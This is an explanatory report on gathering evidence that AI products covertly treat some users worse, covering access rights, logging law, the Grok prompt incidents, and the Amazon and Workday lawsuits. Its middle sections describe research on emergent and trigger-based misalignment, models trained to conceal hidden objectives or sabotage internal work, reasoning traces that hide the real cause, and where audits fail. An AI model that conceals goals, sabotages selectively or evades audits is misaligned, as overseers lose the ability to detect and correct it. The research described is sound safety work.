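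People don't have to give a reason for requesting their personal data. In 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a patient could demand a free copy of dental records to prepare a possible claim against the dentist. That year it also held that a bank's customer could learn when and why staff had looked at his data, which the bank had in its logs. A record that a router sent a particular person's question to a weaker model would very probably count as personal data too.

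For some decisions, the company also has to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court explained what this means in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of the agency's automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the person's data, in terms that person could understand. Handing over a complicated formula would not be enough. It might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

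A rejected loan applicant could ask whether the same application from a newer phone would have succeeded, which is close to a matched test on the company's own system. If the company claims the answer would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

This duty to explain applies mainly to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. A refused loan qualifies, but a mediocre chatbot answer probably doesn't. The GDPR also protects only individuals, so a laboratory that suspected Claude Fable 5 of giving it weaker help could not have filed an access request, although its employees could have requested their own data.

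California gives people a similar right of access, which includes inferences a business has drawn about them. From January 2027, businesses there that use automated tools for significant decisions, such as those about loans and jobs, will also have to explain on request how the tool works and how they used its output.

### What Uber drivers learned by pooling their records

One person's file can show what happened to that person, but comparing classes of users requires many files. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay in the UK led by Reuben Binns at the University of Oxford, combined records of 1.5 million trips from 258 drivers. The researchers worked with drivers, trade union organisers and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers request their data.

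The researchers compared trips before and after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in 2023. An algorithm now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay for each trip, and pay no longer has to rise or fall with the fare. Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation and before drivers' costs, fell from more than £22 to just over £19. Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. Drivers also spent more time waiting for work, their pay became less predictable, and differences between drivers grew. Uber said it did not recognise the figures.

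Drivers needed both their own pay and the passenger's fare to calculate Uber's share, so the fare field made their payslips usable as evidence about the company's pricing.

The study is strong evidence that these drivers' conditions worsened, but weaker evidence that dynamic pricing was the only cause, because demand and the number of drivers can change over the same period. The 258 drivers were also volunteers, and those with falling incomes may have been keener to take part. Growing inequality also doesn't prove that Uber pays some drivers less because of who they are, since drivers work in different places and at different hours. To test that, researchers would have to compare the offers different drivers received for similar trips at the same time and place, and would need the information Uber's algorithm had about each driver.

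### Logging duties under the AI Act

Access rights are useful only if the records exist. The EU's AI Act will require logs for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI that screens job applicants, allocates work according to people's behaviour or traits, assesses creditworthiness, or sets prices for life and health insurance. General chatbots, shopping assistants and grocery pricing systems normally fall outside the category. The debt chatbot would probably be exempt if it only gave advice, but not if it also scored people for loans.

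Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise.

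The duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by a separate deadline in 2030.

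A company could comply with Article 12 of the EU AI Act and still keep logs that are useless for proving unequal treatment. The article requires systems to log events that help identify risks and monitor the system, but it sets a minimum list of fields only for certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition. It doesn't expressly require a credit-scoring system to record experiment groups or the attributes behind each decision. The six-month minimum retention period may also be too short. The Uber researchers could not have compared pay before and after 2023 with only half a year of trips. The logging rules give affected people no right to see the logs, although regulators can demand them.

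### Deleted, incomplete and company-controlled records

Logs are often deleted before anyone suspects a problem. Willison (2025) found that Claude Code kept full session logs on his computer but deleted them after 30 days by default. If that default still applied in April 2026, a user who read the post-mortem on 23 April had no logs from before 24 March, and so no record of how Claude worked before the 4 March change. Companies also have a legal reason to delete logs, because the GDPR forbids them to keep personal data longer than they need it. A court can order a company to preserve its logs, as a US court did with ChatGPT conversations in a copyright case, but the order can't recover logs already deleted.

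Many logs also omit the trait that defines the class. Few companies record their users' race or religion, for example, so an analyst may have to estimate it from names and addresses. These estimates will put some people in the wrong class, and if the errors are unrelated to how the system treated people, they make a real gap look smaller. An analysis that finds no sign of discrimination may therefore have missed it because the estimates were poor.

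The accused company usually designs the log, stores it and selects the extract that others see. It could record the model a user requested where an analyst would expect the model that answered. It could also alter entries later. This would be easier to detect if the company published a daily hash, a short code calculated from the whole log that changes if any entry is changed. But a hash would not help detect entries that the company never recorded.

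Users' own records can help show whether a company has left entries out of its log. Suppose a company omitted 2% of requests, and investigators looked up 200 response IDs that randomly chosen users had saved. The chance of finding at least one missing entry would be 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. But if the omissions all concerned one small class, a random sample of users might include none of its members, and the investigators would have to collect IDs from that class directly.

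## Inspection of the model, its instructions and its training

A log can prove that a router sent owners of old phones to a weaker model, but it seldom shows who wrote the routing rule or why. Someone with access to the product's instructions, code and training records may be able to find out.

### What each component can reveal

The system prompt is the easiest component to read because it is written in ordinary language. Users can sometimes recover it by asking the model to repeat it or by looking at files on their own computer. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) includes a command that reads Codex's standing instructions from such a file. A model may misquote its prompt, so text recovered by asking is more credible if many users get the same wording in new conversations.

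A classifier's definition lists what it is supposed to catch, and its threshold sets how suspicious a request must look to trigger a restriction. An inspector should ask for the test results the company had when it chose the threshold. If those results showed that most false alarms fell on security professionals, the company knew about the harm. A stricter threshold for one type of account would be direct evidence of different treatment.

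Routing rules may name a class of users, such as people with phones more than five years old, or use a stand-in such as message length. If the router is a trained model, there may be no rule to read, so the inspector has to test it with matched requests.

Software teams normally keep a change history, which records each edit, its author, the date and often the reason and the approver. In the old-phone case, the history would contain the engineer's note about frozen screens. If a later update fixed the freezing but the rule remained, that note would no longer explain the rule.

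Training data may contain examples that treat a class badly, and reward instructions specify which answers human raters or scoring software should prefer during training. Investigators can use these records to trace behaviour that nobody intended, as OpenAI did when its models began mentioning goblins unusually often. Users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as everyone else. The company compared answers to the same training tasks and found that the reward for a nerdy style favoured answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. The habit also spread to users who had never chosen the setting. It was harmless, but similar records could explain why users of one setting get worse advice.

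The weights are much harder to interpret. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), a study of how language models handle race and ethnicity, combines three methods. Probes are small classifiers that detect from the model's internal activity whether it encodes a person's race. Attribution identifies the individual units associated with that trait. Interventions change the activity of those units to test whether the answers change. This can establish that a racial cue affects the output, but not how the weights came to produce that effect.

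### Why a dated change is stronger evidence of intent

A line of code or a prompt that names a class of users is strong evidence of intent because it is rarely written by accident. A pattern in the weights is weaker evidence because it could come from text on the internet, the preferences of human raters or a training method that nobody fully understands.

Suppose investigators would find a written rule in 60% of cases where a company deliberately targeted a class of users, but in only 1% of cases where the gap was accidental. Finding such a rule would multiply the odds that the gap was deliberate by 60. If a suspicious pattern in the model's weights appeared in 80% of deliberate cases and 40% of accidental ones, finding it would only double the odds.

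An inspector can also use the date the change took effect to check whether the gap appeared then, and what happened at the company in the days before. But a rule that names old phones proves only that someone meant to treat them differently, not that anyone wished to harm their owners. It may also be unclear whether the rule's author was acting for the company.

### The Grok instruction of February 2025

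In February 2025, users asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, who spread the most misinformation on X, Musk's social network. According to MacRumors (2025), a setting that displays the chatbot's reasoning revealed an instruction to "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation."

This instruction applied to everyone, so it did not disadvantage one class of users, but it is still a useful case because nobody disputes its text. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, confirmed it but said that an employee had made the change without asking for confirmation. According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), Babuschkin also said that Musk was not involved, that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not fully absorbed xAI's culture, and that xAI removed the instruction once people pointed it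 out.

The wording fits that account, but it would fit equally well if a manager had asked for the change. The quick reversal suggests that xAI's leaders did not want the instruction, or did not want it once it was public. Outsiders did not have the change history, which could identify the author and any approver, or the employee's messages, which might show whether someone had requested the change.

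Babuschkin also said he was glad that xAI kept its prompts open. But The Decoder (2025) reported that the prompt included an instruction never to display it, which he said was meant to keep the text from slipping into answers by accident. xAI began publishing its prompts only in May, after a second incident in which someone changed the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May so that Grok would give a specific response on a political topic. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that the change had circumvented its code review. Neowin (2025) noted that the company did not disclose who was responsible.

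Outsiders can test what each change to a model's instructions did if they have the prompts from different dates. The New York Times used Grok's prompts from different dates to ask it 41 political questions through its API. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July 2025. A version for businesses, which runs without these instructions, answered more neutrally. If all the prompts ran on the same model, the instructions caused the shift. They did not control every answer, since Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination.

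Inspectors may also find no instruction. In July 2025, Grok 4 was searching for Musk's opinions before answering some questions. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that the model had inferred it should align with Musk or the company. If that is right, the cause lies somewhere in training, and inspectors may have no written instruction to examine or author to question.

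### How training can disadvantage a group without an order

Betley and colleagues (2025) found that narrow training can spread bad behaviour to unrelated tasks, which they called emergent misalignment. They further trained a language model on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that it gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

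One explanation is that the model learns what sort of character would write such code, then plays that character elsewhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) compared a model's internal activity before and after the training and found several patterns linked to misaligned characters. One of these patterns could predict whether a model would misbehave.

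A model can disadvantage a particular group if its misbehaviour depends on a trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, so a standard safety test would have missed the problem. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were when they mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. The researchers had not trained the model to give bad advice to people at sea.

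A company could disadvantage a political or religious group in the same way. If it trains a model to criticise the group or refuse to discuss it, the model may come to associate the group's name with bad things and do worse work whenever the name appears. Uren reported that CrowdStrike proposed this explanation for DeepSeek's insecure code, but CrowdStrike did not test it. Researchers could test it by training an open model only on political answers and comparing the code it writes for the named groups before and after the training.

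If the developer opened its records, an inspector could look for these differences:

| Record | Suggests an order | Suggests a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | Flawed code for the named group and sound code for others | Political text about the group, but no flawed code |
| Reward instructions | A preference for worse code when the group is mentioned | Preferences about political answers only |
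| Saved copies of the model from each training stage | The gap appears after training on the targeted examples | The gap appears after political training without any code |
| Change history and task notes | A request for the targeted examples | A request to follow political rules, with no mention of code |

Reading the training examples one at a time is not enough. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models fine-tuned only on examples that were each appropriate in its own setting. The models' failure rates on gender equality still rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

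Suspicious text in the training data may also be a false lead. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text linked to the internal patterns behind emergent misalignment, and found stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned. A more convincing test is to repeat the relevant training stage without the suspicious text and see whether the gap in treatment disappears.

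The inspector should do this with the accused company's own model, because results vary between models. The 14-billion-parameter model Nadaf studied gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the security-course version, which should have been safer.

### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers test how well inspection works by planting a hidden behaviour in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores from reward models, the software that grades answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about reward models' supposed biases, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate, and then to exploit some of those biases and conceal its aim.

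Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three uncovered the objective. They searched the data, examined the model's internal activity and used prompts designed to make it reveal what it had learned. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. This suggests that access to the weights and training data helps, though one team's failure is weak evidence that messages alone aren't enough.

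In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same task to AI agents with tools for chatting, analysing data and looking inside the model. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and a system combining many agents' findings succeeded 42% of the time. Tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were crucial. Anthropic had used this task while developing the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

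*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, produced different results. It used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58% without using the target's internals. Tools for inspecting the model's internals usually helped less, and none of the tools searched the training data. On the hardest type of model, the average success rate was 22.2%.

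One of the behaviours was covert differential treatment. The model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this through chat alone, and looking inside the model did not help. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation worked. The model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different laboratories. With this tool, the investigator found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

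These success rates overstate how much an audit can prove. The investigator could make ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any was right. In a real case nobody already knows which guess is right, so each is only a lead that needs a matched test.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lightweight version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage work inside Anthropic, but generally not work elsewhere, and mixed them with two normal models. A human researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours, but the auditor's own reports and scores exposed only one saboteur. The auditor had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two saboteurs, but averaging over about 2,100 conversations per audit obscured them.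 An audit for unequal treatment could fail in the same way if it reports only average quality. The saboteurs were also easy to catch because nobody had trained them to hide the sabotage.

An audit that finds nothing cannot prove that a model has no hidden rule, because cryptographers have shown that a model can contain planted behaviours that no feasible inspection would find.

### Reasoning traces as evidence

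Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Any mention of a class of users in this reasoning is a valuable lead, as the Grok case showed, but the class may have affected the answer even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave seven models pairs of job, loan or university applications that differed in one attribute. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one applicant, citing their debts relative to income, and approved the other, reasoning that good credit outweighed the same debts. Either explanation would look sensible to someone who read only one of the files. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, only 12.4% of the responses cited religion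 as a reason.

The full reasoning trace is usually more informative than the final answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions and checked whether 12 open-weight models acknowledged a hint that had changed their answer. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. A simpler keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. An investigator should therefore ask for the original traces, since many apps show users only a summary. The exact rates are uncertain because different ways of classifying the same responses gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

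A model's confession can also be false. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered the internal activity of their test models to make them more honest, the models often reported faults they didn't have. A model's statement that it disfavours some group therefore needs corroboration from other evidence.

### Proving that everyone gets the same system

An accused company that wants to prove it runs one system for everybody could start with a cryptographic commitment, by publishing a hash of its weights, system prompt and routing code. An inspector who later receives the files can recalculate the hash to confirm that they are the same ones. Users can compare hashes to check that the company gave them all the same one. However, the company's servers might still be running different files from the ones it hashed.

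Hardware attestation lets a user's device check what software a server is running. A chip in the server measures the software as it loads and signs the result, and the device checks the signature before it sends a request. Apple uses this method for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its devices. It lists the approved software in a public log, and the devices refuse to send data to a server running anything else. Apple also passes requests through another company's relay and uses anonymous credentials, which makes it hard to single out a particular customer. The content of a request could still reveal what class of user sent it.

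Attestation works only if the chip keeps its signing key secret from whoever controls the server, here the accused company. In October 2025, researchers extracted such keys from fully updated Intel servers using an attack called TEE.fail. They needed physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that an answer came from the committed model, and anyone can check it without seeing the weights or relying on a trusted chip. The main obstacle is the amount of computation it needs. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the proof has to cover the random numbers. Otherwise the company could generate several answers and give the worst one to users it disfavours.

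None of these methods proves equal treatment. In the old-phone case, every customer could receive a valid proof that the same router had handled their request, even though its code sends old phones to the smaller model. The same weights may serve one language worse than another, and the company could add different hidden text to users' messages before the part of the process that the proof covers. Proving a specific claim, such as that the router never receives information about what kind of phone the customer has, would be more useful. Even then, the router could rely on a stand-in such as the app version, so an investigator would still have to compare the answers given to old and new phones.

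## Internal documents obtained through litigation

In the old-phone case, an analyst's ticket reporting the gap to her manager would show that the company knew about it. Neither outside tests nor the router's code could reveal the ticket, but the consumer group could demand it in discovery if it sued in a US court. Discovery is the stage before trial when each side can compel the other to hand over evidence.

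### How discovery works

The group first files a complaint, and the company usually responds with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the group has no case even if every allegation is true. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing calls this "basically a legal 'So what?'" To survive the motion, the group must allege specific facts that make its claim plausible. That is difficult when the treatment is covert, because the best facts are in documents the group can't demand until the case survives. A matched test or a saved log can supply the facts the complaint needs, even if it would be too weak to win a trial. Many government agencies have an easier start because they can demand documents before they sue.

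Many consumer contracts also send disputes to private arbitration, where discovery is usually much narrower.

If the case goes ahead, the group can request documents that are relevant and not too burdensome to produce. The company has to hand over only what is in its "possession, custody, or control". It will object to a request for everything about bias, so the group would do better to ask for tickets from a specific period that mention the routing rule. The group can also send written questions and take depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath, normally for up to seven hours each.

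Source code is usually a trade secret, so the judge issues a protective order that limits who may see it and what they may do with it. Typically, the group's expert reads the code on a computer with no internet connection and can print only a few pages.

A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant records, which includes switching off automatic deletion. If it loses irreplaceable electronic records, the judge can order steps to repair the damage to the other side. The harshest penalties, such as telling the jury to assume that the lost messages were unfavourable, apply only if the court finds that the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. In February 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for such an assumption in an antitrust case against Amazon, because executives had used self-deleting Signal chats. Amazon replied that it had never hidden anything, according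 to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc*.

### What messages can prove

While tests and logs can measure how much worse a product works for owners of old phones, internal messages can show what the company was trying to do, when it learned of the harm and which alternatives it rejected. If a colleague had suggested fixing the frozen screens by shortening the larger model's answers, and the manager had refused because the smaller model was cheaper, the company could no longer present the rule as a purely technical fix. In a disparate-impact case, the refusal would also help show that a less harmful option existed.

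Employees joke, exaggerate and guess about things outside their own work, and lawyers pick the most quotable lines from thousands of messages. A line such as "we're cheating these people" is far more persuasive if its writer was looking at the routing data when they wrote it.

### The FTC's case over Amazon Prime

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, its subscription for faster delivery and other benefits. The suit is the leading American case on dark patterns, and much of the dispute was over internal documents. It wasn't about AI, and the affected shoppers had no obvious trait in common.

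In its *Amended Complaint* (2023), the FTC alleged that Amazon and its leaders had "knowingly duped millions of consumers" into joining Prime, and that the company had made cancellation needlessly hard. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad", which the FTC took as a reference to Homer's epic about a long war, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Violated Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, Judge Rules*.

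Judge John Chun let the case proceed in 2024. According to Ballard Spahr's (2024) summary of his ruling, a reasonable shopper who clicked an orange button offering free two-day delivery might not know that the click started an automatically renewing subscription.

Notes from a 2020 meeting record that Doug Herrington, the head of Amazon's retail business, called "subscription driving" a "shady world" and Jeff Bezos the company's "chief dark arts officer", according to Courthouse News' *FTC urges judge to hold Amazon in 'bad faith' for withholding evidence* (2025). In another comment that the FTC published, someone at Amazon described leading consumers to unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer".

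Less colourful documents may be better evidence. Employees exchanged emails under the subject line "Prime Customer Confusion", and an in-house lawyer thanked colleagues for a meeting about "unintentional Prime sign-ups". These phrases refer directly to the problem in the FTC's complaint, whereas a remark about a shady world could refer to the whole subscription business. In a memo for a May 2021 meeting, staff discussed customers' concerns and recommended changes to the sign-up and cancellation pages. Amazon itself stated that those present had agreed to act on the sign-up process. After that meeting, it would have struggled to argue that its managers had not been told about the problem.

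The FTC also argued that Amazon had rejected or delayed designs that would have made cancelling easier, as *Amazon to pay $2.5 Billion to settle FTC case* reported. If a jury had accepted this, it could have inferred that the difficulty of cancelling was at least partly deliberate.

### Nearly 70,000 withheld documents

Amazon kept many of these documents from the FTC for years by claiming privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. This protection is narrower than many employees assume, because under the test Chun applied, it covers a communication only if the primary purpose is to give or get legal advice.

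In the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* of 14 March 2025, Judge Chun ruled on Amazon's privilege claims over papers about the May 2021 meeting. Amazon argued that everything said there was privileged because the meeting's purpose was to get legal advice on the FTC's investigation. Chun read eight disputed documents himself and allowed Amazon to black out one sentence. The memo had a "privileged" header but contained business analysis written by people who weren't lawyers. A lawyer posted only links in the meeting's group chat. Chun also ordered Amazon to describe what had happened at the meeting, because privilege protects what people tell their lawyers but not the underlying facts.

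Amazon then reviewed its privilege claims again and withdrew 91% of them. Between April and late May 2025 it released 69,909 documents, more than twice as many as it had produced during the FTC's whole investigation. The discovery deadline was 25 April.

The *Order* (2025) of 10 July from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington describes some of what Amazon had withheld. An employee who was not a lawyer told another to mark anything about "accidental/uninformed sign ups" as "P&C", or privileged and confidential. Someone added a lawyer to the email chain about customer confusion to make it privileged. Jamil Ghani, one of the executives the FTC was suing, sent colleagues a news article about the investigation and told them to be "diligent" about "marking docs and emails". He testified in his deposition that he had never told anyone to mark a document as privileged regardless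 of whether they were seeking legal advice. The lawyer who thanked colleagues for the meeting on unintentional sign-ups also told them to delete the slides "because of its sensitive content and lack of Privileged & Confidential markings". A copy survived, and Chun found no legal advice in it.

These instructions are also evidence of knowledge, because an employee who labels every document about accidental sign-ups must know that the subject is sensitive. But a worried employee might do the same in a company that had done nothing wrong, so the labels don't prove that Amazon caused the sign-ups on purpose.

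Amazon's lawyers answered that business and legal advice are hard to separate, and that the company had redone its review without waiting for a court order. Chun was unconvinced and held that withholding the documents until the deadline or later was "tantamount to bad faith" and appeared to be an attempt to gain a tactical advantage.

The penalties were mild. In June, Chun's *Order* (2025) gave the FTC 90 more days of discovery at Amazon's expense. It also barred Amazon from using documents it had produced after 19 March to support its own case unless it got permission. In July he added only a formal reprimand. The FTC had hoped that a finding of bad faith would help it extend its claims further back in time and seek up to $400 million more for customers.

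### What the court decided about Prime

On 17 September 2025, Chun ruled on the issues he thought needed no trial. The FTC and Amazon settled on 25 September, three days after the jury trial began, which left the other issues undecided.

| Issue | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Amazon took billing details before disclosing all the important terms | Chun ruled that it did and that this broke the law |
| Executives' responsibility | Chun ruled that two of the three would be liable for any violations by Amazon, because they knew of the problems or recklessly ignored them |
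| Shoppers joined without informed consent | The FTC alleged it, and no jury decided |
| Cancelling was not simple | The FTC alleged it, and no jury decided |
| Amazon knowingly tricked millions of people | The FTC alleged it, and Amazon neither admitted nor denied it |

According to MediaPost, Chun's main finding against Amazon rested on images of the company's own pages, not on leaked jokes or withheld emails. The images showed the order in which Amazon asked for billing details and disclosed the terms. Anyone with a browser could have collected them, but they couldn't show what the executives knew.

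The cancellation claim needed a trial because the facts were open to argument. According to Goodwin's *FTC Settles With Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), customers who clicked "End Membership" had to confirm their decision three more times before the membership ended.

Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and to add a clear button for declining Prime. The FTC estimated that 35 million people had been affected. In the order, the defendants "neither admit nor deny" the allegations, and in a statement quoted by Fortune, Amazon maintained that it and its executives had "always followed the law". The FTC still describes the documents as proof that executives knowingly discussed unlawful practices. That is one party's view, and the size of the payment doesn't make it a finding, because a company may pay to avoid the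 risk of a larger award or to keep more of its emails from being read out in court.

### Mobley v. Workday

A case about hiring software had a very different result on privilege. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's recruiting software, which has optional AI features, including one that compares an applicant's skills with a job posting. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. The judge dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed a disparate-impact claim, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

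A quick rejection suggests that software made or shaped the decision, but the plaintiffs needed data to show whether the software treats older or Black applicants worse. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on three of their requests.

The plaintiffs wanted the data, code and results from Workday's own bias tests, and Judge Beeler refused. According to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, she relied on Workday's statements that its lawyers chose the data, that the purpose was legal advice rather than business, and that it had never submitted the data to a regulator. She also relied on an earlier case that distinguished raw data, which isn't privileged, from a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it, which can reveal the lawyer's thinking. Workday had advertised its bias testing in a public "AI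 Fact Sheet", but Beeler held that mentioning the tests outside court did not waive the privilege.

The second request was for records of people who had applied to Workday's customers. Beeler refused this too, because Workday did not have the legal right to obtain the data on demand. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) traces this to Workday's standard contract, under which each employer owns its content. The plaintiffs can subpoena the employers, but some employers had told them to ask Workday instead. Beeler encouraged everyone involved to resolve the issue.

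The plaintiffs won the third request, and Workday has to hand over its workforce diversity filings, which federal agencies use to check for discrimination. Workday uses the same AI tools to hire its own staff, so Beeler considered the filings relevant to whether the company knew of possible disparities. But the filings are a poor substitute for the bias tests. The standard form, EEO-1, counts employees by job category, race and sex, but not by age, which is the basis of the largest group claim. It also leaves out rejected applicants.

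The plaintiffs asked the trial judge, Rita Lin, to overturn the ruling on the bias tests. On 24 June she upheld it as "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law", according to *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter by Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July Lin also refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision to allow disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law.

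Nobody has yet proved or disproved the central accusation. In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Workday now uses the gaps in the data in its defence. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises filings in which the company argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the discovery data contains no ages. The plaintiffs' lawyers may be partly to blame for their position. In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that they appeared to have left whole volumes of Workday's documents unread for months.

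Workday also points out that plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. A rejection alone is therefore weak evidence of biased software. But people joined the lawsuit because they had been rejected, so their reports would look alike even if the features made rejection more likely. To find out whether the features had that effect, an expert would need the rejection rates of all applicants, by age, with and without the features.

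### Should a company's bias tests stay secret?

The argument for privilege is that a company may stop testing if it has to give its opponents every unfavourable test result, and then nobody will find the problem or fix it. Confidentiality also lets a lawyer ask engineers blunt questions and get honest answers. The plaintiffs keep their right to the raw facts, so in principle they can run their own tests.

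That right may be of little use in practice. Workday's customers hold the applicants' records, and the plaintiffs alleged that Workday had not kept its audit data from 2023 and 2024. Workday's tests may therefore be the only good measurement of whether the tool disadvantaged anyone during those years. The plaintiffs objected that a company can't make technical work privileged by "parking an attorney on a datafile", as Houston Harbaugh summarise their argument. Houston Harbaugh call the ruling a roadmap and advise clients to have lawyers choose the data and methods from the start. If most companies follow that advice, future plaintiffs will rarely see a bias test.

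It is hard to know how many companies would stop testing, because privileged tests leave no public record. Some would have to continue because the law requires it. New York City, for example, requires annual bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, and a company will find it harder to claim privilege for a legally required test. A duty to test and publish would therefore preserve much of the evidence without exposing lawyers' advice.

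Privilege also limits what the company can argue. If Workday told a jury that its tests had found no bias, it would probably have to hand over the results. While they stay hidden, neither side can treat them as evidence for its case.

Judges applied the same legal test to both companies' privilege claims, rejecting Amazon's and upholding Workday's. Amazon had labelled ordinary business papers as legal, whereas Workday described a programme its lawyers had designed. But Beeler relied on Workday's account, supported by a declaration from an in-house lawyer. One of Amazon's in-house lawyers had also certified, under penalty of perjury, that the company's privilege logs set out its basis for withholding documents, and Amazon later dropped 91% of its claims. It would be safer for judges to read a sample of the documents themselves, as Chun did.

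### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

Discovery can also reach ordinary users' conversations with an AI. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted. That obligation ended in September.

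The publishers first asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024, with names and other identifying details removed. It later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that seemed relevant. The publishers insisted on all 20 million, partly because conversations without copied articles were also relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence.

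OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case, and that users had confided in ChatGPT without expecting a newspaper's lawyers to read their conversations. Removing names also does not fully protect users, because people reveal themselves in what they write. In 2006 AOL released search records with users' names replaced by numbers, and New York Times reporters identified one user from her searches.

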